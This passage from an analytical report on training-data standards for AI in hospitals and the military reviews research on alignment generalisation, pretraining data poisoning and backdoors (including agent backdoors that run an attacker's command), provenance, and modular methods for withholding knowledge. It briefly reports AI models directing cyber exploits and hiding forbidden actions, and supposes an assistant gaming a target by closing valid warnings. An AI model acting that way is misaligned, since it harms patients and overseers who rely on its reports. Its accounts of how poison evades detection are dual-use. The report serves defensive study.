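Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

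This is an overall judgement rather than the result of one experiment, and it doesn't settle whether a different corpus would have helped. It still deserves weight because it comes from inside the company and draws on newer models. It is also compatible with the earlier findings. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training that generalised poorly before they found better ones, which they checked on a limited set of tests. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder for a developer to notice where training has failed to generalise.

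Post-training seems to work best when someone has already identified the fault and can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise post-training methods for ten known failures, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. Each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten failures had public benchmarks, and a hospital's own problems usually won't have them.

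### What a buyer can correct afterwards

A hospital can probably correct any fault that it can describe and test for. Suppose its medication assistant withdraws a warning whenever a doctor objects. Pharmacists can write training examples in which the assistant politely stands by a correct warning and explains why, then test it on kinds of objections that the examples didn't include. Anthropic's results suggest that the examples should include reasons and cover varied situations, although those results concern ethics rather than medication doses. The hospital should also repeat its other safety tests after fine-tuning.

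Unforeseen situations are harder to cover in post-training. Suppose the hospital later allows the assistant to close its own warnings and instructs it to keep the number of open ones low. The assistant could meet the target by closing valid warnings. If nothing in post-training resembled this situation, its behaviour would depend more on how its pretraining text portrayed AI systems under pressure. The hospital could add examples once somebody thought of the problem, but it would do better not to let the assistant close warnings.

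Some improvements have to come before post-training, but they don't require a new corpus. A buyer with access to the base model could add documents about good conduct at the end of pretraining, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, and then do its own post-training. In these experiments the documents always came before post-training, so there is little evidence that adding them to a finished model would work as well. Most hospitals lack the staff to train a base model this way and will buy a finished one. Before signing, they should ask whether the developer added safety data, at what stage, and whether the developer's protections will stay in place when the hospital fine-tunes the model.

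For behaviour, then, only a weak form of the premise holds. Post-training alone can leave behind tendencies that a different corpus would have changed, at least in fairly small models, but the remedy in most of these experiments was to add something to a general corpus. Far fewer removed material, and this had less effect. Taking out discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices from 34 to 28 percent, while adding good examples lowered them to 9 percent. The results therefore give little support to a content standard aimed at behaviour. They give more support to a documentation standard, because the hospital can't find out what a developer added, or when, by testing the finished model.

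All these corrections also depend on the buyer knowing what to look for, or at least on the fault showing up in ordinary testing. Someone who plants a fault in the corpus can design it to stay hidden until a particular phrase appears in the input, and such faults can survive post-training.

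## Poisoned data, traceable sources and the case for separate military models

Data poisoning is planting text in a corpus so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Some poison creates a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a particular phrase or symbol, called the trigger. Other poison has no trigger and teaches the model something false. Suppose somebody wants the hospital's medication assistant to overlook dangerous doses of one drug. A backdoor would make it overlook them only in orders that contain the trigger, while a planted falsehood might make it do so in every order. The opponents' plan for the hospital relies on post-training to correct faults and on testing to find them, so it would fail against poison that survives post-training and doesn't show up in tests.

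### Poison that survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 percent was poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Separate models received poison with different aims:

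- to produce gibberish when the trigger appears
- to repeat confidential instructions when the trigger appears
- to obey harmful requests when the trigger appears
- to favour one product over a rival, or a false fact over a true one, without any trigger

Only the poison meant to make models obey harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 percent of a full corpus, were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. Another possible reason is that the post-training included many examples of declining harmful requests and presumably none for the other behaviours. That would match the results on ordinary faults, where post-training works best on problems somebody has already identified.

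The gibberish attack persisted even when poisoned data made up only 0.001 percent of the corpus. Without the trigger, these models wrote as fluently as clean ones.

The difficulty of poisoning a large model may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If the share mattered, poisoning even 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's corpus would take 5.5 billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.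 For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute poisoned documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn something, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. If this holds at larger scales, attacks on big models get easier, because a bigger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

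But gibberish is easy to teach, and a hospital would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole of training. They trained models to be agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer by issuing commands. The poison made up 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus and was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. All the post-training data was clean. The table shows the percentage of test requests on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

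| Parameters | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Trigger planted in material the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and the base models' average benchmark scores were within one point of the clean models'. An assessor who looked only at benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

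Hu and colleagues' attack took far more than 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the corpus contained about half a million poisoned documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, a planted trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run. The constant number of documents in Souly's experiments therefore shouldn't be assumed to be enough to poison any model.

Results also conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15 percent. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so both trends may be real.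 Both teams' models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

The premise that post-training can't replace a better corpus is therefore stronger for tampering than for ordinary misbehaviour. Post-training removes some poison, but a developer who doesn't know what the poison does can't tell whether it is gone. Testing more orders wouldn't help the hospital much either. The calculation that 30,000 trials without a failure show a failure rate below one in 10,000 assumes that failures are random, but an attacker can choose a trigger that appears in no test order. Even if the trigger were a phrase found in one order in 10,000, the test set would contain it only about three times, and the resulting mistakes would look like ordinary errors.

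### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

A January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* suggests that testers can miss even poison without a trigger, which should be easier to find because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, where team leader Eric Oermann works, corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. The most popular open medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned.

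That share is one token in 100,000, or 55 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 55,000 documents, which is a lot for one attacker to get past filters. A smaller amount might be enough if the number of documents matters more than the share here too, but Souly's experiments didn't cover medical falsehoods.

The benchmarks probably didn't detect the poisoning because their questions cover all of medicine, with only a few on any one topic. A model that has learned a false claim about one drug can still pass a licensing exam.

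Oermann's team also built a safeguard that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a network of established medical facts. In a simulation it caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. This supports the opponents' approach, because the safeguard checks the finished system and needs no information about the corpus. The safeguard suits the medication assistant less well, because when the assistant wrongly lets an order pass, it makes no statement to check. The hospital would have to run every order through the knowledge graph separately. That is worth doing for known interactions, but it doesn't cover the cases the hospital wanted a language model for.

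The hospital could also ask the assistant directly about every pair of drugs it stocks and have a program check the answers against an interaction database. However, a model that answers a question correctly may still make the wrong decision. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight existing models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and trained matching copies on true ones. A simple program then picked each country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of those cities.

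After heavy exposure to the false statements, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100 percent of direct questions. In the game, however, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Their share of correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so in most models the poisoned data also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the planted claim.

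When trained on half as many false statements, two of the models still answered the direct question correctly for nearly half the countries. Yet those countries made up 38 of the 81 games in which the pick switched from the true capital to the false one. Ordinary variation between two truthfully trained copies would explain only four or five such switches. The experiment used continued training rather than pretraining from scratch, and capitals are simpler than drug doses. Still, the hospital would do better to test the assistant on complete orders than on questions about drugs.

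### The chance of finding poison by reading

If tests of the finished model can miss poison, an assessor might look for it in the corpus instead. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and assessors read a million documents chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 0.22

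The same million poisoned documents would make up a tenth of a corpus of ten million, and the assessors would almost certainly find some of them, 25 on average.

This assumes that a reader recognises poisoned text on sight. Gibberish would stand out, but a false claim about a drug might fool anyone except a specialist. Hu and colleagues found that effective poison can read like ordinary text. The next table therefore includes a case in which readers recognise only one poisoned document in ten.

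| Corpus size | Chance of finding any, if readers recognise all poison | Chance if they recognise one in ten | Documents to read for a 95 percent chance, if they recognise all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion documents | 22% | 2.5% | 12 million |
| 10 million documents | Almost 100% | 92% | 120,000 |

At three minutes a document, one person would take about 25 years of full-time work to read a million documents. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned document would take about 300 years of reading for the large corpus and three for the small one. A regulator could realistically pay for three years. Once the assessors found one poisoned document, they could also search the rest of the corpus for similar text.

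Software can read every document, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones if an attacker plants many. If an attacker plants 250, a filter that catches 60 percent leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly's experiments. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter has to catch 99 percent to leave the same number. Attackers can also test their text against publicly released filters before planting it.

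#### Whether a small corpus is easier to target

Opponents can object that a small corpus is easier to audit but also easier to attack. An attacker who knows that a model will learn only from certain medical journals and one hospital group's records can plant poisoned text there. An attacker targeting a web crawl would waste most of the text they planted. Graf and colleagues estimate that outsiders could get text into the final corpus through only about 0.13 percent of web pages, because most pages don't accept outside text and developers' ordinary filters remove most of the rest. That is still larger than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

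An attacker wouldn't need more poisoned documents for a small corpus, either. Ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, enough to train a model with about 500 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In Souly's experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a model of roughly that size.

The objection is sound, but strict control of the corpus mostly changes who can carry out the attack. Anyone can put text on the web, but few people can write in a hospital's records or get a fabricated trial past a journal's editors. Strict control would therefore stop most strangers but leave the hospital exposed to its own staff and suppliers. If the hospital has recorded who supplied each document, it can at least trace a suspicious one to its source.

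A more serious practical limitation is that a model with 500 million parameters is too small for most of what the hospital wants. The hospital would probably take a general model that somebody else pretrained and train it further on its own small, audited corpus. Its assessors could then vouch for the ten million documents in that corpus, but not for the billion used in pretraining.

### What tracing the sources can achieve

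A provenance standard controls who can add text to the training data and proves that nobody has altered the text since. It doesn't rely on anyone recognising poison, so it is a reasonable defence against poisoned text that looks like ordinary prose, although it does nothing about a trusted source that is wrong or dishonest.

Records of where training data came from are also useful after an attack. Suppose a regulator discovers that a drug forum had been full of planted falsehoods for two years. A developer with good records can find out within hours which model versions, if any, trained on that forum and which customers use them, instead of guessing. Clinical researchers often share pretrained models, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, so one poisoned model could end up in many hospitals' tools.

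Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. They mention using more text from trusted sources and less from anonymous ones. A developer who followed this advice strictly would lose some of the informal text that the medication assistant needs. A model doesn't separate what it learns from the two kinds of text, so a compromise that used anonymous text for everyday language and well-traced text for facts about drugs might not work.

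They consider it more practical to check what the agent does, since nobody can guarantee clean data. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent must issue the malicious command to do any harm. The hospital can similarly protect itself from some poison by never letting the assistant approve or change an order. As with the knowledge graph, though, these checks can't help when the assistant fails to give a warning.

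So tracing the data matters most for systems whose harmful failures are hard to see from outside. It also matters more as the stakes rise, because poisoning, unlike an accidental fault, is aimed at a chosen target. A hostile state might go to great trouble to make an army's software fail on a particular day, but hardly anyone would do the same to spoil a hospital newsletter.

### The argument for separating military models

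Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, apply this kind of reasoning to armed forces. Their subject is AI used for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets, which they regard as the military use with the clearest life-or-death stakes for civilians. They conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West added that defence systems already have to meet established assurance frameworks and that foundation models should not be an exception. Their case for separation can be set out in steps:

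1. If a system's failure can kill people, assessors must be able to trace what went into it.
2. Commercial models learn from web text that nobody has traced and that anyone can add to.
3. Later training, testing and safeguards don't make up for this.
4. Armed forces should therefore keep their models for such work separate from commercial ones.

Safety engineering largely supports the demand for traceability, since its assurance levels require more evidence of how a system was developed as the possible harm grows. But medical device makers, for example, may use software of unknown origin if the rest of the design limits the harm it could do. An army could similarly argue that having an officer review every proposed target is a sufficient safeguard, but this is true only if the officer has the time and information to disagree.

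The claim about commercial models is broadly true. A few developers, including the Allen Institute, publish their whole training corpus, so an assessor can at least search it. But tracing a sentence to a web page doesn't necessarily show who wrote it or why.

The poisoning studies support the third step well for backdoors, but less well for a targeting system's ordinary errors, which testers can measure if they have realistic cases.

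The argument's last step is its weakest, because a separate model isn't necessarily traceable. If an army pretrained its own model on the same web crawl, the model would be just as exposed to poisoned data. An army could get traceability without separation by requiring commercial developers to document and protect their data, or avoid the problem by keeping language models out of targeting. The argument therefore supports a provenance standard for the most dangerous functions rather than separate models. Separation would help mainly by keeping details of the system away from outsiders and giving the army control over who handles the data.

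Khlaaf and colleagues also give a reason for separate military models that is unrelated to poisoning. Commercial models learn from personal information, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably stop that information from contributing to surveillance and targeting. An adversary who obtains such a model gains some of the same ability. A separate military model wouldn't solve this, because the personal information would remain in the commercial one. The remedy would be a content standard for commercial training data, based on the potential for misuse rather than how critical the deployment is.

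#### Replies to the argument

One objection to separate military models is that they would lose too much capability. Armed forces have a lot of text, but much of it is repetitive, and the traceable part is unlikely to approach the trillions of tokens in a general corpus. A model trained only on that part would be small, and it might misread an unusual message that a general model would understand. This objection is strong against a purely military corpus, but weaker against a well-traced mixture of military text and published books, journals and news, which could be much larger.

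Another reply is that commercial developers release stronger models every few months, and an adversary can use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's September 2026 report that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A military model that took two years to build might therefore be weaker than one that anybody can download. This matters a great deal for cyber defence, but less for choosing targets, where a mistake can't be undone and a slower, better understood system may be preferable. The price of keeping a separate model up to date is a further problem.

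Supporters of commercial models can also argue that the data are already public. Any intelligence service with a copy of a web crawl has the personal information in it, and models trained on that information are free to download. Removing it from future commercial models wouldn't erase these copies. But old information becomes less useful as people move house and change jobs, and a model may connect scattered details faster than an analyst could. Insulating personal data would therefore still have some benefit, though it would be slow to take effect.

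### Military and federal practice in the United States

The United States has mostly moved towards adapting commercial models and restricting who may use them and for what. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Of the recent American measures, this would come closest to changing what a military model learns from. It would improve coverage by adding military text that the general corpus lacks, but the models would still have been trained on the original web text, including any poisoned data in it. A model trained on classified data also has to stay on secure networks in case it repeats that data, so the military version would be kept separate from the commercial one even though both had learned from the same web text.

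On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million troops and civilian staff are getting access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

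A Chinese news item citing the Pentagon's website, 凤凰网's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026), gives further details. Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT for long documents and logistics planning, and Grok for research and tracking supplies. The companies may not train on the government's data, and nobody may use either model for combat or targeting.

These rules change where the data go and what the models may do, but nothing in the reports suggests that the models have a different pretraining corpus. The ban on targeting deals with criticality directly by keeping the models away from the functions where a failure would do the most harm, which is consistent with part of what Khlaaf and colleagues want. But the ban depends on everyone agreeing where those functions begin. A model that helps plan ammunition deliveries isn't choosing targets, but soldiers could die if it gets the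 quantities wrong.

In Congress, the concern is who made a model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The investigation examined the models' origin, data and training (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs' 12 recommendations also include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system.

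Part of the chairs' reasoning resembles the traceability argument. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairs also warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The poisoning studies show that such differences are technically possible, but not that any Chinese developer has planted one.

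Banning models by their developer's country would give little protection against text that outsiders plant on the web, because American and Chinese developers presumably collect many of the same pages. A ban makes more sense if the suspected attacker is the developer. A dishonest developer could publish a clean corpus and train on something else, so documentation would offer little protection. A buyer could check only by repeating the training, which few could afford. Excluding the supplier is crude, but no data standard would adequately replace it for a customer who can't trust the developer or repeat the training.

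The ban would therefore change which models federal contractors may use without setting any requirements for the replacement's training data. It would allow an American model with undisclosed training data but exclude a Chinese model with a fully published corpus. The bill of materials could improve traceability more than the ban, provided it lists the training data as well as the model's name and maker.

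## The cost of giving each deployment its own training data

If a hospital, a poison centre and an army each need different training data, somebody has to pay for each model and somebody has to check the data. The fifth premise of the argument for scaling is that the models can be built and the data checked at an affordable cost.

The cost depends mainly on how many *capability profiles* a developer wants to offer, where a profile is the set of abilities one version of a model should have. For example, the public might get a version without virology knowledge, while a biodefence laboratory gets one with it. If the developer creates these versions by filtering the training data, it has to train each one from scratch on different text, so N profiles need N pretraining runs.

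### One frontier run and five

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million. Epoch multiplied an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, based on electricity and the falling value of purchased chips, gave the same total. The number of hours is uncertain because it is based largely on xAI's often vague public statements.

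At that price, five profiles would cost $2.45 billion. If customers could have any combination of four restricted subjects, the 2⁴ = 16 profiles would cost $7.8 billion.

Estimates of the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4 would cost well above $1 billion. But in the Epoch data that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, which run to July 2026 and cover only some models, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also gives hundreds of millions for 2026 frontier models, and $1 billion to $3 billion for those of late 2027. The highest figure for a 2026 run, $1.5 billion, comes from a scenario model in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the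 AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

The table compares these prices with the cost of a much smaller model. The Olmo 3 figures are based on an assumed rate of $2 an hour for each of the 1,024 processors used over about 56 days of pretraining and post-training.

| Model | One profile | Five profiles | Sixteen profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | $2.8 million | $14 million | $44 million |
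| Grok 4 | $490 million | $2.45 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Frontier model in 2026, highest estimate | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $24 billion |

The largest developers could afford five profiles. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and four extra runs at Grok 4's price would cost about a fifth of that. These developers would probably rather spend the money on a stronger model. A hospital couldn't pay for even one frontier run, but a group of hospitals could pay to train a model the size of Olmo 3.

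Giving each deployment its own training data will get cheaper, because the price of a given level of ability falls over time. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for single-digit millions in 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. However, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* attributes such savings to post-training free base models. A hospital that saves money this way also has to accept whatever data the base model was trained on.

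### Cheaper ways to make several versions

With *branching*, a developer pretrains one base model on filtered text, copies it, and trains each copy further on one restricted subject mixed with general text. Pretraining, the expensive part, happens only once. But the developer has to run several complete models, which is wasteful if, for example, only a few laboratories use the one trained on virology.

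*Adapters* avoid this waste. The developer freezes the filtered base model and trains a small set of additional weights for each subject. Everyone uses the same base model, and trusted users also get an adapter. A hospital could train one on its own records. The main doubt is whether so few weights can store the knowledge of a large subject. Branching and adapters both keep restricted text out of the base model, so removal should be about as robust as with filtering.

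With *unlearning*, the developer instead trains one model on everything and then trains it further to do badly on a restricted subject. This takes little compute and works on models that already exist, but it mostly hides the knowledge rather than removing it. In a test in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model that had unlearned biology needed 13 million tokens of biology text to recover that knowledge fully, while models trained on filtered text needed 85 to 92 million.

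A developer can also leave the filtered model as it is and give trusted users a search tool with access to restricted documents. This needs no further training, and the developer can withdraw access immediately. The tool suits a laboratory that consults known protocols better than the poison centre, where staff may not know what to search for. It also doesn't stop users from pasting in material they find elsewhere.

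### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every batch of text can change all of a model's weights. The training program calculates each change from the *gradient*, which measures how each weight affects the prediction error. What the model learns about viruses is therefore spread across weights that also handle grammar and cooking.

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, limits which weights each batch of training data can change. A batch about viruses, for example, can change only the weights set aside for that subject. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned from those batches.

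*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a version called GRAM. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights known as the MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. During training:

- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. The program always updates the module, but updates the core and the rest of the shared network only some of the time.
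- On a general batch, the core runs and learns as usual. Occasionally a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
- Modules that the program doesn't select for a batch neither run nor change.

If x is the input to a layer's block, the output is

core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where each E is a module and each m is 1 or 0. To withhold virology from a user, the developer sets that module's m to 0. A developer who releases the weights would have to delete the module first, since anyone could otherwise turn it back on.

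### What the GRAM experiments found

The team measured each ability by how well a model predicts text on that subject. Prediction error, or loss, is hard to compare between subjects, so they converted it into a *compute ratio*:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline on D)

M is the model under test, D is a set of text, and the baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. L⁻¹ gives the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a particular loss. If the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, and GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 12,000, then GRAM's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for withheld ones.

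A small first test used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of them restricted. The first column of figures gives the compute needed for five profiles, as a multiple of one ordinary run. The last four columns are compute ratios. "After retraining" means after a short attempt to restore the withheld topics.

| Method | Training cost | Complete models to run | General text | Permitted topic | Withheld topics | Withheld, after retraining |
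| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filtered models | 5 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching | 1 | 5 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Adapters | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | About 1 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GRAM | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

GRAM came very close to the filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. Adapters and branching seem to remove more knowledge, but they did worse on general text, so part of their apparent forgetting is probably due to the models being weaker overall. Retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning.

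Letting restricted text update the core improved performance for trusted users but also increased leakage to everyone else. When the team never allowed these updates, the compute ratios were 0.88 for the permitted topic and 0.69 for withheld ones. When they always allowed them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had only about 40 million tokens. Training on restricted text updated the core half the time, and a fifth of general batches also used a randomly chosen module.

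GRAM again roughly matched five separately filtered models, and so did adapters. But when the team turned on all four subjects at once, GRAM remained as good at virology as before, while the model with adapters got worse at every subject. One GRAM run could therefore supply all 16 combinations of subjects. At Grok 4's training cost, that run would cost about $490 million, compared with $7.8 billion for 16 separate runs.

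The team then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, both filtered models and GRAM fell further behind the baseline on withheld subjects while staying close to it on general text. The team suggests that small models mostly learn generic language from any text, whereas larger ones learn more subject-specific content. The trend is encouraging, but the team ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and above. GRAM's result on the permitted subject at 5 billion is also unusually good because the team changed part of the training procedure at that size.

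These tests may make removal look more secure than it is, for two reasons. The retraining attack used about half a million tokens per subject, while the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 300 million. The team also labelled text by its source collection, so everything in the general web collection counted as general, even though some of those pages must discuss viruses or computer security. All the models, including the filtered ones, could learn from those pages.

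### When the labels are wrong

A developer of a real model would face the same problem, because no classifier finds every page about a subject. With filtering, the model learns as much from a page the classifier misses as from any other page. Gradient routing can do better, because once a group of weights has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change those weights most, an effect the researchers call *absorption*.

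Shilov and colleagues tested it with a related method that sorts text into three groups. When the program trains on text labelled as restricted, it updates only the weights set aside for that text. It switches those weights off when it trains on text labelled as safe, and trains normally on unlabelled text.

Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove and leaving some of it unlabelled. When 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the finished model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This means that less than 1 percent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

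Languages are easy to tell apart, so their second experiment is more relevant to hospitals. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using the site's automatic topic labels. One filter removed biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same number as after strict filtering.

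The model learned everything else more slowly, and making up the difference would take 5 or 6 percent more computing. On a $490 million run, that would cost $25 million to $29 million, far less than a second run.

GRAM also handled missing labels better. When the team removed half the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio for withheld subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters.

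### What one modular model can't provide

The largest of these models has about a hundredth as many parameters as Beam, the recent downloadable model, and nobody has shown that the saving holds at frontier size. The GRAM team also did not test how post-training affects the separation. A developer who post-trains the whole model on virology questions might teach the core some of what the module was supposed to contain. The fivefold figure also excludes the considerable engineering work needed to build GRAM into a commercial training system.

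Storing every subject in one model creates a security problem as well. Someone who steals the full GRAM model gets all its modules, including the virology that a filtered public model would lack. A mistake in the access settings could also turn a module on for the wrong customer.

Both methods still need labels for a good part of the restricted text, and neither addresses poisoned data or poor records. A poisoned web page looks like general text, so training would put its effects into the core, which every customer uses.

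So these methods mainly lower the cost of meeting content standards. They could also help with coverage, since a developer might put a hospital's records in a module that only the hospital can use. But the hospital would have to hand over the records before pretraining, whereas it could train an adapter on its own premises at any time.

### What an assessor can verify

An assessor with access to a corpus can check proportions quite cheaply. Suppose a source may contain at most 5 percent unwanted material, as in the Chinese standard, and the assessor wants to measure the share to within half a percentage point at 95 percent confidence. The number of randomly chosen documents to read is

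1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 7,300

At three minutes each, that is about nine weeks of work, and a larger source would take hardly any longer. Software can also search the whole corpus for particular terms, so a hospital could count the documents that mention both liquorice and digoxin.

Proving that a corpus contains no forbidden material is much harder. As with the hospital's test orders, finding nothing forbidden in a sample of 30,000 documents only shows that the true share is probably below one in 10,000. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain almost 100,000 forbidden ones. At this scale, nobody can check a rule that a corpus must contain "no" material of some kind, unless software can recognise that material reliably.

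To check for dangerous knowledge, an assessor can test the model instead of reading the corpus. They can question it, then retrain it on the restricted subject and see how quickly the knowledge returns. This retraining takes little enough compute that an assessor could repeat it many times. Testing the model wouldn't work for provenance, because a model's answers don't show who wrote its training text.

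The developer could still have trained on different data, and repeating the training to check would cost about $2.8 million for Olmo 3 or half a billion dollars for Grok 4. Letting assessors observe the original run or inspect its logs would cost less, but the developer would have to cooperate from the beginning.

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to try any of this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, and did not disclose the training dataset's size for several of the most resource-intensive ones. Regulators could still require confidential access, as they do for other trade secrets.

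### What open documentation costs in performance

Developers who publish their corpora can still train strong models. Stanford HAI reports that a later version of Olmo 3 achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits careful data selection, although training in step-by-step reasoning must have helped too. The comparison covers only those benchmarks, and there are now stronger models than Grok 4. Even so, documenting a corpus doesn't appear to make the model worse.

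Restricting the sources of training data can make a model less capable. The Common Pile, a public corpus released in 2025, contains only openly licensed and public-domain text. Its developers used it to train 7-billion-parameter models, which did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, then about two years old. Newer models of that size had been trained on far more text than the Common Pile contains.

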